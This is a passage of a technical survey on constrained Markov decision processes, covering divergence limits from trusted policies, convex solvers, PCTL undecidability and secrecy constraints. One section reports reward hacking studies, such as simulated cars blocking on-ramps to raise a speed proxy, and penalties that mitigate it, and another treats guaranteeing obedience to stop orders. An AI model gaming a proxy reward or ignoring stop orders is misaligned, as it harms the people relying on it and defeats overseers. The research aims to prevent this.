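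A policy with memory can have a higher divergence than D(x). In the earlier two-step example, suppose the trusted policy tosses a separate fair coin at each step. A policy that tosses one coin and uses it for both steps has the same occupancy measure, so D(x) = 0. But each of its two trajectories has probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, so its divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The requirement therefore fails the equal-occupancy test when memory is allowed. This does no harm, because the stationary policy with a given occupancy measure always has the lowest divergence. If a policy with memory satisfies the limit, the stationary policy that the planner recovers by division also satisfies it and earns the same reward.

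A limit on D restricts the probability of every event in a trajectory, including events such as "two risky actions" that no constraint on the occupancy measure alone can express. This is because grouping trajectories by whether the event happens cannot increase the divergence. If an event has probability 1% under the trusted policy, a limit of 0.1 keeps its probability under the new policy below about 8%, and a limit of 1 keeps it below about 36%. If the trusted policy never takes an action in some state, the new policy can't either, because the divergence would be infinite.

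### What a linear substitute loses

Suppose the trusted policy in the two-step example takes the risky action with probability 0.2 at each step, and the agent's total divergence from that policy may be at most 0.1. The agent can use the whole allowance at step 1, by taking the risky action with probability 0.395 there and 0.2 at step 2, or divide it equally, by taking the risky action with probability 0.335 at each step.

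The simplest linear substitute is a separate cap for each step. With a cap of 0.335, the agent cannot exceed the divergence limit by taking more risks, but it loses almost a third of the possible improvement if only the first risky action earns a reward. A cap of 0.395 avoids this loss but allows 0.395 at both steps, which gives a divergence of 0.2, twice the limit.

In the working/hazard example, by contrast, the substitution is exact. The polytope is a line segment, so any closed convex subset of it is an interval, which two linear constraints can describe. If the trusted policy chooses "fast" with probability 0.1, a divergence limit of 1 lets the agent choose it with probability at most 0.261, which is the linear constraint x ≤ 2.49. Curvature matters only when the agent can vary at least two quantities independently.

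### Matching demonstrations

Another way to stay close to trusted behaviour is to limit the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and an expert's. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that limiting the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries, or the sum of those differences, still gives a linear program. Limiting the Euclidean distance gives a second-order cone program, which is convex but not linear. An operator with no strong reason to prefer Euclidean distance can keep the problem linear by using one of the other two distances.

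Grontas and colleagues note that such a limit is also useful when the model of the environment is reliable only for familiar behaviour. They also give a constraint for cases where the true cost table is uncertain but known to belong to a set. It limits the largest increase in expected cost over that set. This constraint is always convex, because a maximum of linear functions is convex. If the set is a polytope, the constraint can be written as linear inequalities, one for each corner.

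### Varied behaviour and predictable behaviour

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits. If qᵢ are the entries of x scaled to sum to 1, the entropy is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. It is 0 when all visits are to one place and log n when they are spread equally over n places. Entropy is concave, so requiring it to be at least m is a convex constraint, like requiring a minimum level of welfare.

An upper limit on entropy, which would keep the agent predictable, is not convex. A robot that always takes the north corridor has entropy 0, and so does one that always takes the south. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an entropy of 0.69, so a mix of two policies that meet the limit can exceed it. An operator who wants predictability can instead list acceptable patterns, such as "at least 90% of trips go north", each written as a linear constraint. The planner then solves one linear program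 per pattern and keeps the best result.

Divergence requirements have the same asymmetry, since a requirement to stay close to a reference is convex but a requirement to stay away from it is not. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* illustrates this with two algorithms. GAIL learns from demonstrations by minimising a divergence between the agent's visits and the expert's, which is a convex problem. DIAYN trains a set of skills to visit different states by maximising the same kind of divergence, which is not convex.

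A linear constraint may suit the operator's purpose better than a minimum entropy. Suppose a patrol covers three districts and its entropy must be at least 0.95. The patrol may then give one district only about 10% of its visits, if the other two share the rest equally. Requiring at least 20% of visits in each district is linear and slightly stricter, because every policy that satisfies it also has an entropy of at least 0.95. If visits to only two of the districts give any reward, the stricter rule reduces the share of rewarded visits from about 90% to 80%. But it expresses the operator's aim more directly if that aim is to avoid neglecting a district.

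### Caps on visits

A cap on visits to a state is linear, because it limits a sum of occupancy entries:

Σₐ x(s,a) ≤ u(s).

*Duality between density function and value function* (2019) applies such caps to robot navigation and traffic control, and uses them to couple several MDPs, as when many vehicles share a road. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* adds minimums and allows both kinds of bound on individual state-action pairs. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) enforces caps by adjusting the agent's learned values to penalize visits to crowded states, so standard learning algorithms still work.

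Caps also offer a linear way to stay near a trusted policy. If x₀ is the trusted policy's occupancy measure, the operator can require

x(s,a) ≤ 3 · x₀(s,a) for every state s and action a.

Then any non-negative expected cost is at most three times its value under the trusted policy, even if nobody specified that cost. If x counts total visits and entering the danger zone ends the run, the same bound applies to the probability of entering it, so a 1% risk can rise to at most 3%. A KL limit allows a few rare state-action pairs to become much more common as long as the average log ratio stays small.

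### How planners solve convex problems

When the transition probabilities are known, general convex solvers can handle these problems, although Grontas and colleagues warn that such solvers scale poorly. A planner with only a linear solver can first solve the problem without the nonlinear constraint. If the solution breaks that constraint, the planner adds the tangent plane at that solution as a new linear constraint. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so the new constraint removes that solution without removing any that satisfy the original constraint.

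In the two-step example, suppose the aim is to maximise the sum of the two risky-action probabilities. Starting from caps of 0.395, the linear program gives a sum of 0.79. Adding one tangent reduces this to 0.686, still above the true maximum of 0.670. More tangents would bring the answer as close to 0.670 as the operator wants.

If the curved function is the objective, a planner can solve a sequence of ordinary MDPs by the Frank–Wolfe method. In each round, it uses the slope of the objective at the current average occupancy as the reward, finds the best policy for that reward and adds that policy's occupancy to the average. Suppose the patrol must match an expert who spends 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in three districts. If the objective is half the squared Euclidean distance, the reward for each district is the expert's share minus the agent's average share so far.

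| Round | District chosen | Average shares so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | Second | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 3 | Third | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 4 | First | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 5 | Second | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| 10 | First | 50%, 30%, 20% |

Each round's policy stays in one district, and only the average across rounds matches the expert. Zahavy and colleagues identify this method as one of the original algorithms for learning from demonstrations.

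The same paper describes a more general method as a game between two players. A convex function equals the highest of its tangent planes, so to minimise it, one player picks a policy and the other picks the tangent plane, or cost table, under which that policy does worst. For any fixed cost table, the first player faces an ordinary MDP. If both players use suitable learning algorithms, the average policy after K rounds is within about 1/√K of the best value, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Each convex constraint adds a multiplier, which the second player also controls. If the function is not convex, the game still gives a lower bound on the best achievable value.

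Averaging is awkward when the policy is a neural network, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. The agent would have to store every policy and pick one at random. Grontas and colleagues avoid this with operator splitting, which alternates between two simpler problems. The first is to solve an MDP with a quadratic term that keeps the solution near the previous one, and the second is to find the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. The solutions themselves converge, so no averaging is needed. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the method detects this and returns a policy that violates it as little as possible. Constraints based on demonstrations can easily be impossible to satisfy, because the expert may have worked in a slightly different environment.

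Other methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. Among these, primal-dual methods extend to convex constraints. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that one such method reaches the global optimum if some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. Tightening the constraint slightly during training also eliminates the remaining violation without slowing convergence.

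This works even though the problem is convex only in the occupancy measure, not in the policy's parameters. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024) show in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* that a gradient method cannot get stuck at a suboptimal point if a change of variables makes the problem convex and small changes in the new variables always correspond to small changes in the old ones. They use the function −x² to show how the method can fail without the second condition. Setting u = x² turns the function into the straight line −u, but a method that minimises −x² between 0 and 1 gets stuck if it starts at 0, where the slope is zero although the function is at its maximum. A gradient method can get stuck in a similar way at a policy that never visits some state, because changing the policy's actions there has no effect on its occupancy measure.

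*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) covers constraints that are convex only after the change of variables, which Fatkhullin and colleagues do not. It also doesn't need a policy that satisfies the constraints with a margin. For large state spaces, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe transitions with a small set of known features. Their agent does its own exploration, but their method handles safety limits only as penalties.

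The table shows how the work grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

| Method | Main assumption | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare | 1/ε³ iterations, or 1/ε² if the objective is strongly concave |
| Bai and colleagues | A simulator that can start from any state and action | 1/ε² samples, with no constraint violation |
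| Fatkhullin and colleagues | Constraints are convex in the original variables | 1/ε³ samples |
| *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* | Smooth functions | 1/ε gradient evaluations |
| Lin and colleagues | Known features, and penalties instead of limits | 1/ε⁴ runs with fresh data each round, or 1/ε² if the agent reuses old data |

The last figure comes with an additional error that depends on the class of policies the agent can represent.

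### Penalising divergence to prevent reward hacking

Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward. In reward hacking, the agent earns a high proxy reward by doing something the designer never intended. For example, in a traffic simulation studied by Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy was average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

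Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that a trusted policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the trusted policy does. They then prove a bound on the improvement over the trusted policy, with each reward measured in its own standard deviations:

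true improvement ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which equals the new policy's average of x(s,a)/x₀(s,a), minus 1. Its square root is a weighted distance between x and x₀, so an upper limit on χ² is a convex constraint. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy has to improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If the proxy improves by 0.8, the true reward improves by at least 0.25.

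This argument favours penalising divergence in occupancy over the usual penalty on action probabilities. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the trusted policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Small differences add up in the formula for D. With γ = 0.99, an average divergence of 0.01 per step totals 1 over the trajectory, enough for a 1% risk to reach 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a true improvement. They treat a chatbot's single reply as one action, so in that case the two kinds of penalty coincide.

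They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments, with five training runs per setting. To penalise occupancy, they trained a second network, a discriminator, to estimate how much more often the agent visits each state-action pair than the trusted policy does. The table shows the median true reward in the four environments where the penalties differ, using each method's best penalty weight.

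| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

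The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in all four. The difference was by far the largest in the glucose task, where the action penalty didn't improve on the trusted policy at all. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. Counting only states instead of state-action pairs nearly eliminated the gain in the traffic task, with a score of −2.18. In the chatbot task, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the trusted policy and 9.16 without a penalty.

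These results depend on using the true reward to choose the penalty weight, but a designer would not have the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this point in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and instead choose the assumed correlation by worst-case performance. Their agent maximises its reward under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This is still a convex problem, because performance is linear in x for any fixed true reward, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. It also gives a tighter bound, guaranteeing an improvement of 0.28 instead of 0.25 in the example above.

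Liu and colleagues also found that the original discriminator had too little training, so the agent still visited state-action pairs that the trusted policy never visits, where the bound does not apply. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance.

A more basic difficulty is that the behaviour the designer wants may itself be far from the trusted policy. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained a trusted policy, a hacking policy and an intended policy in four gridworlds. They checked whether any penalty weight would rank the intended policy above the other two. They did this with two divergences and two ways of turning learned values into policies in each gridworld, for 16 combinations in total. In nine combinations, no weight worked for any of the ten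 training runs. Every run had a weight that worked in only two combinations.

Replacing the penalty with a hard limit would not help. Suppose the intended policy gains 4 units of proxy reward at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy gains 15 at a divergence of 5. Under a limit of 2, an agent can still hack in 40% of runs and follow the trusted policy in the rest. By convexity its divergence is at most 2, and it gains 6 units, more than the intended policy. The intended policy can be optimal under a limit only if it gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. The same condition determines whether a suitable penalty weight exists.

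Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Before learning from a surprising experience, their agent predicts how it would behave if it learned from it and if it did not. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the agent's current estimate of its own performance. This agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but it needs initial data that contains no reward hacking.

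### Expected frequencies and actual runs

An occupancy measure averages over infinitely many runs, but a robot may have to perform well in a single run. This makes no difference for a linear objective, because the expected score of a run equals the score of the expected frequencies. For a convex or concave objective, the two can differ, as they did for welfare. The average entropy of single runs is never higher than the entropy of their average frequencies, and the average distance of single runs from an expert is never lower than the distance of their average frequencies from that expert.

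Suppose an agent chooses freely between two places for 12 steps and has to match an expert who spends a third of the time in the first. A policy that goes to the first place with probability 1/3 at every step matches the expert's frequencies in expectation, but it makes exactly four visits there in only 24% of runs. An agent that counts its visits can match the expert in every run.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show that this gap affects imitation, entropy and risk objectives. In three small environments, they compared the best policy for expected frequencies with the best policy for a single run, simulating each policy 1,000 times. The single-run policy always spread its visits evenly over the states in a six-step exploration task, and always matched the expert's shares of 1/3 and 2/3 in a 12-step imitation task.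 The expected-frequency policy sometimes failed in each task. A five-step task with a CVaR objective gave a similar result. In the exploration and risk tasks, the single-run policy was deterministic but needed memory to react to what had already happened in the run.

They also bound the loss from optimising expected frequencies when the agent will have n runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

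4LT · √( 2S · log(4T/δ) / n ),

where T is the number of steps, S is the number of states and L measures how sharply the objective can change. The loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but the formula is too loose to show how many runs are enough. With three states, six steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 138/√n. Such an objective can't vary by more than 2, so the bound is uninformative below about 4,700 runs.

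The remedy is again to add memory. Mutti and colleagues extend the state to include the whole history and give the agent its score as a reward at the end of the run. The expected score is then linear in the extended model's occupancy measure, as expected welfare was. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With three states and 50 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of states. If the score depends only on how often the agent visits each state, the memory only needs to hold the visit counts. There are only 1,326 possible sets of counts in the same example, although the number still grows quickly as states are added.

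## Which requirements are not about visit frequencies at all?

Some requirements cannot be checked from a single trajectory. They may concern what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, whether it could do something it chooses not to do, or how its behaviour in one run compares with that in others. A few of these become linear constraints after some preparation. For others, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable policy exists.

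### Orders that never come

Suppose an agent must stop if its operator tells it to, but the operator never gives that instruction in the model. The state "told to stop" then has zero occupancy under every policy, so two agents that differ only in whether they would obey have the same occupancy measure. The requirement therefore fails the equal-occupancy test. Adding memory does not help, because there is no instruction to remember.

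Abel and colleagues use such a case as their simplest example of a task that no reward can express. The agent starts in the left of two states and can never reach the right one. The task is to take action a₂ in the left state and a₁ in the right. A policy that takes a₂ in both states fails the task, but it earns the same return as a correct policy under any reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply that this is not a fair objection to rewards. They define a goal as a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and compare policies only by the histories those policies produce. Two policies that always produce the same histories are therefore equally good by assumption, and a preference between them does not count as a goal under their definition.

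This reply is convincing if the model is right, since nobody will ever observe a difference. But people write rules like "stop if told to" for situations that their models leave out or treat as impossible. A planner that relies on such a model computes zero occupancy for "told to stop", and recovering the action there means dividing zero by zero. If someone then does order the agent to stop, it does whatever the software defaults to.

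When the right response is a single action, the designer can delete the other actions from the "told to stop" state before planning. When it is a longer procedure, such as pulling over and switching off, the planner has to compute it, which requires the state to have some occupancy. The designer can provide this by starting a small share ε of modelled runs in "told to stop", which changes α(told to stop) in the flow constraints from 0 to ε. The expected number of ignored orders is then a sum of occupancy entries, and requiring that sum to be zero is a linear constraint that works for any positive ε.

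A positive limit on ignored orders should be relative, such as "ignore at most 1% of orders", which is also linear. If ε = 0.001 and each run contains at most one order, the agent ignores at most 0.001 orders per run on average, so every policy satisfies an absolute limit of 0.01.

The extra runs can also loosen limits that are averaged over all runs. In the working/hazard example, suppose 10% of modelled runs start with an order to stop, and the agent obeys and meets no hazards. A limit of 0.9 expected hazard visits over all runs then allows an average of 1 per ordinary run. The best policy chooses "fast" with probability 0.617 instead of 0.549, although ordinary runs are no safer than before. Multiplying the limit by 0.9, the share of runs that are ordinary, corrects this.

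Finally, the remedy covers only the situations the designer lists. An order on a steep slope and an order on level ground are different states, so a share of runs must start in each. The same applies to states that differ only in memory, such as a record of how long the agent has been working. Obeying an order at the start of a run does not imply obeying one ten hours later.

### Staying able to return

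An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a return possible, even if it never returns. Skalse and Abate call a task like this modal because it concerns what is possible and not only what happens. They define a modal reward as a function R(s, a, P) of the state, the action and the environment's transition function P. For example, the agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot get back to the start.

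A modal reward is vacuous if some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way whatever P is. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any particular P, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does so for every P.

Both parts follow almost directly from the definitions. For the first, substituting the known P into R(s, a, P) leaves a function of s and a alone. The theorem matters because many natural instructions are not vacuous. Skalse and Abate's objection to rewards fitted to one environment also applies here, since the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return.

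This objection is weaker for a planner that solves a linear program over occupancy measures, because the program needs the transition probabilities anyway. For each state, the planner can compute the highest probability of returning to the start under any policy, then set a limit of zero on visits to states where this probability is too low. If the environment changes, the planner recomputes the list of these states, but the rule stays the same.

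With some thresholds, a state can count as acceptable even though the robot is forbidden to leave it. Suppose a robot works in a yard, and the only way out is a ramp. The ramp takes it to a landing with probability 0.9, and otherwise it slips into a pit and never gets out. From the landing, a door leads home with certainty. The best chance of getting home is 1 from the landing, 0.9 from the yard and 0 from the pit. If the operator requires at least 0.9, the yard is acceptable and the pit is not. But a zero limit on visits to the pit also forbids the ramp, so a robot that enters the yard must wait there forever, even though the yard was acceptable only because the robot could use the ramp to get home.

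A threshold of 1 avoids this problem. If the robot can return from a state with certainty, it can take a route on which a certain return is possible from every state, so the rule never blocks its way home. In the example, this threshold would keep the robot out of the yard entirely. An operator who can accept some risk should instead limit the probability of ever entering the pit, for example to 10%, which is an ordinary limit on first entries to a danger zone.

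Skalse and Abate also sketch a method for agents that have to learn P. The agent learns a separate value function for each ability and includes these values in its main reward. It learns them with an update rule such as Q-learning, which estimates the best achievable value even while the agent follows a different policy. To discourage states from which the agent could quickly reach danger, they suggest subtracting the value of reaching danger from the main reward, using a low discount factor such as 0.7 to calculate that value. If entering danger earns 1 and ends the run, a state one step from danger has a value of 1, and a state ten steps away has a value of about 0.04. They did not implement the method, and they warn that an agent that mostly pursues its main reward may explore too little to learn what it is able to do.

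Once the agent has learned these values, they are fixed numbers attached to states, so a limit on their expected total is linear. Such a limit is useful partly because the simulator used for training may understate the risks. Keeping away from states near danger gives the agent some protection against this error, whereas avoiding only danger itself gives it none.

### Ability under the agent's own policy

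"Able to return" could also mean that the agent's own policy would probably bring it back. This requirement is stronger. It is often not the intended one, since a robot that could go home but stays out working all day would violate it. It suits service guarantees, such as "at every moment, the chance of answering within five steps is at least 95%".

Under the own-policy requirement, whether a state is acceptable depends on what the agent will do there, so the requirement cannot be reduced to a list of states to avoid. To see how this affects the occupancy measure, suppose the landing also has a hatch, which is quicker than the door but leads home with probability only 0.9. One policy sends the robot to a job in the yard, then up the ramp and through the door. Another sends it to a job on the landing, then through the hatch. Both policies satisfy the rule that whenever the robot is in the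 yard or on the landing, its chance of getting home must be at least 0.9.

If a fair coin toss picks between the two policies, the robot visits the landing 0.95 times on average, 0.45 from the yard and 0.5 for the landing job. Dividing the expected count of each action there by 0.95 gives a stationary policy that takes the door with probability 0.45/0.95, or 0.474, and the hatch with probability 0.526.

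| Chance of getting home | Yard-job policy | Landing-job policy | Stationary policy recovered from the even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the yard | 0.9 | Never visited | 0.853 |
| From the landing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.947 |

The recovered policy breaks the rule in the yard. So even if the agent may use only stationary policies, the acceptable occupancy measures do not form a convex set, and no list of linear constraints can describe them.

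Memory helps if the task has a fixed length. When the state contains the whole history, the rule becomes one inequality for each history that ends in the yard or on the landing:

probability of that history followed by a return ≥ 0.9 × probability of that history.

Both sides of the constraint are linear in the extended model's occupancy measure, and histories that never occur impose no restriction. But there are exponentially many histories, and infinitely many if there is no deadline.

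### Probabilities inside probabilities

Linear temporal logic describes what happens along one trajectory, so it cannot express these requirements about ability. Branching-time logics can, because they also describe what could happen from each state. The standard one for random systems is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its basic expression is "from this state, event E has probability at least q", and E can refer to states where another such expression holds. For example, PCTL can require that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of a crash exceeds 1%.

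*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two questions about such rules. In model checking, each probability in the rule may refer to a different policy, for example when "able to" means what the best policy could do. In synthesis, a single policy has to make the whole rule true. Model checking PCTL in an MDP is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer, but synthesis is much harder.

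A rule without nesting, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9", can be written as a linear constraint using the methods for reachability. A nested rule can amount to an either-or choice. Suppose chance sends the agent to room A or room B with equal probability, and the rule is "with probability at least 1/2, the agent enters a room where its chance of acting carefully is at least 0.9". The agent satisfies the rule if it always acts carefully in A and never in B, or the reverse. If it tosses a coin to choose between these two policies, its chance of acting carefully is 1/2 in both rooms, and the rule fails. Recording which room the agent is in does not help, since the state already includes it.

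Such rules can also single out policies that linear programs can't. In a construction from Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, an agent without memory makes three choices in a cycle, taking a certain action with probabilities p, q and r. The rule requires

pq = qr = rp = 1/2,

so all three must equal 1/√2, or about 0.707. If a system of linear constraints has rational coefficients and only one solution, that solution is rational. No such system can pick out a policy with irrational probabilities.

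### When no algorithm can find the policy

The main result of Brázdil and colleagues is that synthesis for PCTL is undecidable when policies may use memory. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every finite MDP and PCTL rule, whether some policy satisfies the rule. This holds for both deterministic and random policies, even if rules are built only with "and" and "or" from simple facts about states and four expressions: "eventually" with probability 1, with positive probability, or with probability exactly 5/8, and "always" with probability 1.

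The proof makes the policy imitate a computer program with two counters. The policy stores a number by repeating an action that many times, and each repetition halves the probability of what comes next. The probability of a certain event is then 1/8 plus two binary fractions, one set by the counter's old value and one by its new value. The two fractions add up to 1/2, for a total of exactly 5/8, only if the new value is the one the program prescribes. A satisfying policy exists only if the program can return to its first instruction infinitely often, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 5/8.

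The table shows how the answer depends on the rules and on the policies allowed.

| Rules | Policies | Can an algorithm tell whether a policy exists? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of PCTL | Deterministic, no memory | Yes (NP-complete) | Earlier work cited by Brázdil and colleagues |
| All of PCTL | Random, no memory | Yes, in exponential time | Earlier work cited by Brázdil and colleagues |
| The four expressions without "exactly 5/8" | Deterministic, with memory | Yes (EXPTIME-complete) | Brázdil and colleagues |
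| All four expressions | Deterministic or random, with memory | No | Brázdil and colleagues |
| All four expressions | Any finite amount of memory | No | Brázdil and colleagues |
| A rule with time limits, imposed at every reachable state | Deterministic, with memory | Yes, in doubly exponential time | Bordais and colleagues |
| A rule with time limits, imposed at every reachable state | Random, with memory | No | Bordais and colleagues |

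A program can try finite-memory policies one by one. It will eventually find one that satisfies the requirement if such a policy exists, but otherwise it may never stop.

The last two rows cover promises about service, such as "at every reachable state, the chance of reaching a good state within five steps is at least 95%". The logic that Bordais and colleagues study also allows comparisons, such as "a good state within 5 steps is at least twice as likely as a bad one within 10", and they prove that this larger logic is undecidable. If the rule has no nesting and no strict inequalities, a program can confirm that no random policy satisfies it, but may run forever if one does, which is the reverse of the finite-memory case.

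Some nested safety rules are still solvable. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) studies rules of the form "with probability at least q, condition A holds at least until A and B hold together", where A and B may contain further rules of the same form but no "or". The paper enforces these rules with linear inequalities on individual transitions in an extended model. Its algorithm finds a policy, possibly random and with memory, whenever some policy could satisfy the rule with every threshold slightly higher. The algorithm repeatedly improves lower bounds on probabilities rather than solving one linear program. The paper lists synthesis for full PCTL with such policies as an open problem, but the 2006 theorem already settles it, because full PCTL can state all four expressions in that theorem's proof.

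Their work also suggests a linear substitute. Each rule in their class has a condition on states that involves no probabilities, such as "powered and not overheated". An agent that always stays in states meeting this condition satisfies the full rule. Requiring zero visits to all other states is therefore sufficient, although it may rule out many acceptable policies.

A designer who combines several nested rules may also want to know whether they are consistent. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether some random system satisfies a given PCTL formula, even if the formula's only time operators are "eventually" and "always". The question had been open for more than 30 years. This problem differs from synthesis, where the environment is given.

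### Hiding a secret

The requirement that an observer cannot infer a secret is a hyperproperty, which means it compares trajectories with one another. No single trajectory can violate it, because what an action reveals depends on how often the agent would have taken the same action if the secret had been different.

Simple cases are linear. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent takes one visible action, A or B. Action A is useful if the secret is 0, and B if it is 1. The operator wants the observer never to be more than 60% sure of the secret. For action A and secret 0, this means

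x(0,A) ≤ 0.6 · ( x(0,A) + x(1,A) ),

and the other combinations give similar inequalities. The best policy takes the useful action with probability 0.6. Complete secrecy requires each action to be equally likely under both secrets, which is the same constraint as demographic parity between two fixed groups.

Over several steps, the sequence of actions can reveal the secret even when visit frequencies are the same for both of its values. Suppose that, as in the earlier example with safe and risky actions, the agent chooses two actions with a single coin toss when the secret is 0 and with a separate toss for each when it is 1. An observer who sees two different actions then knows that the secret is 1, and this happens in a quarter of runs. If the planner recovered a stationary policy here, the agent would use separate tosses in both cases and reveal nothing. In larger models, however, the state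 can link one visible action to the next, so the planner has to add the observer's record of the run to the state. The 60% limit then requires a few linear inequalities for each possible record. With two visible actions and 20 steps, there are about a million complete records.

General languages for such requirements can also compare different policies, and they place no limit on the length of a run. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) independently introduced logics of this kind for MDPs. Both prove that model checking is undecidable in general but decidable if policies are deterministic and have no memory. Bordais and colleagues note that both proofs rely on "eventually" without a time limit. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* also gives approximate methods for policies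 with memory, one of which searches only policies with a bounded number of memory states.

The decidable case is poorly suited to secrecy, because hiding information often requires randomness. In the one-step example, a deterministic agent either ignores the secret and takes the useful action half the time, or uses the secret and reveals it completely. Only a random policy can take the useful action 60% of the time.

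## What breaks when the policy must be deterministic, sees only part of the state, or answers to two time scales?

So far, we have assumed that the agent can carry out any policy the planner recovers by division, but often it can't. An operator may forbid random choices, or a robot's sensors may not tell two states apart. One policy may also have to satisfy limits that use different discount factors or different transition models. Each restriction removes policies, and the occupancy measures of those that remain usually don't form a convex set, so the whole problem can be nonlinear even when each requirement is linear on its own.

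### No coin tosses

*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) points out that deterministic policies need little computation and are easy to run in distributed systems. In the working/hazard example, however, the best deterministic stationary policy within the limit of 0.9 hazard visits is "always careful", which earns 10 instead of 14.1.

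Letting a deterministic policy depend on the time step recovers most of the loss. A policy that is careful for six steps and fast from then on has only 0.81 expected discounted hazard visits and earns 13.69. Five careful steps would give 0.901 visits, just over the limit. The large loss comes from ruling out randomness and memory together.

In larger models, even finding the best deterministic stationary policy is NP-hard. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved this by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some route through a network visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures*, write out the construction. Each node is a state, each arc is an action that leads along it with certainty,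 and the agent starts at node 1. If a deterministic stationary policy returns to node 1 every k steps, its discounted number of visits there is

1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1/(1 − γᵏ).

If a deterministic stationary policy returns to its starting node every k steps, its discounted number of visits to that node is 1/(1 − γᵏ). If it never returns, the number is 1. With n nodes, we add one linear constraint requiring this number to equal 1/(1 − γⁿ). A deterministic stationary policy satisfies the constraint only if k = n, in which case its loop passes through every node.

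Random policies can satisfy the constraint without solving the problem. With five nodes and γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to node 1 must sum to 2.44. In a network from Eshragh and colleagues, the agent can follow the short loop 1→4→5→1, or leave it for node 2 and then move between nodes 2 and 3 forever. If it chooses the loop with probability 0.81 whenever it is at node 1, each return has weight 0.81 × 0.9³ = 0.9⁵, so the visits sum to 2.44. A linear program may return this policy instead of the Hamiltonian cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, because both correspond to corners of the same polytope.

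A single upper limit on cost is easy to satisfy, since an ordinary MDP solver can find a deterministic policy with the lowest cost. Meeting two targets at once, such as an upper and a lower bound on visits, is harder. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that deciding whether a constrained MDP has a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, for both finite and infinite horizons.

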